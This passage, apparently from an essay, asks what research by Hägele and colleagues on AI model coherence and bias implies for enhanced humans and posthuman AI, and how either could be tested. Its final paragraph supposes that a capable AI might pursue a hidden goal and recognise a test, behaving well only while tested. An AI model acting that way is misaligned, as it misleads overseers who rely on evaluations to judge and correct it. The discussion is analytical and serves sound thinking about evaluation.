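Little of this applies directly to cyborgs and enhanced humans. Fine-tuning can adjust parameters throughout a network to fit new examples, whereas an implant or a drug acts on a brain that keeps most of its old connections and memories. The closest comparison is an opinion survey that Hägele and colleagues include. Some participants ranked 60 people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But only 11 people did the ranking, and they relied on their impressions, so the survey is very weak evidence about what an enhanced person would want.

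The experiments are more useful as a guide to testing enhanced people. Doctors who improved someone's memory would need to look for changes in behaviour unrelated to memory, and to watch what the person did as well as asking what they wanted. Testing people would also be harder than testing AI models. Researchers can ask a model the same question 30 times from the same starting point and keep the old version for comparison, but a person remembers being asked before and, unlike an emulation, has no saved copy.

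A posthuman AI built with present methods would resemble today's models more closely than any altered human would, so the findings about training are more relevant to such an AI. But Hägele and colleagues could calculate bias only because they knew the right answers. If a posthuman reached a conclusion that nobody could check, people could still measure how consistently it did so, but they could not tell whether it was mistaken or pursuing a goal of its own. It might also recognise a test and behave well only during it, so a good score would be weaker evidence of good behaviour in a more capable system.
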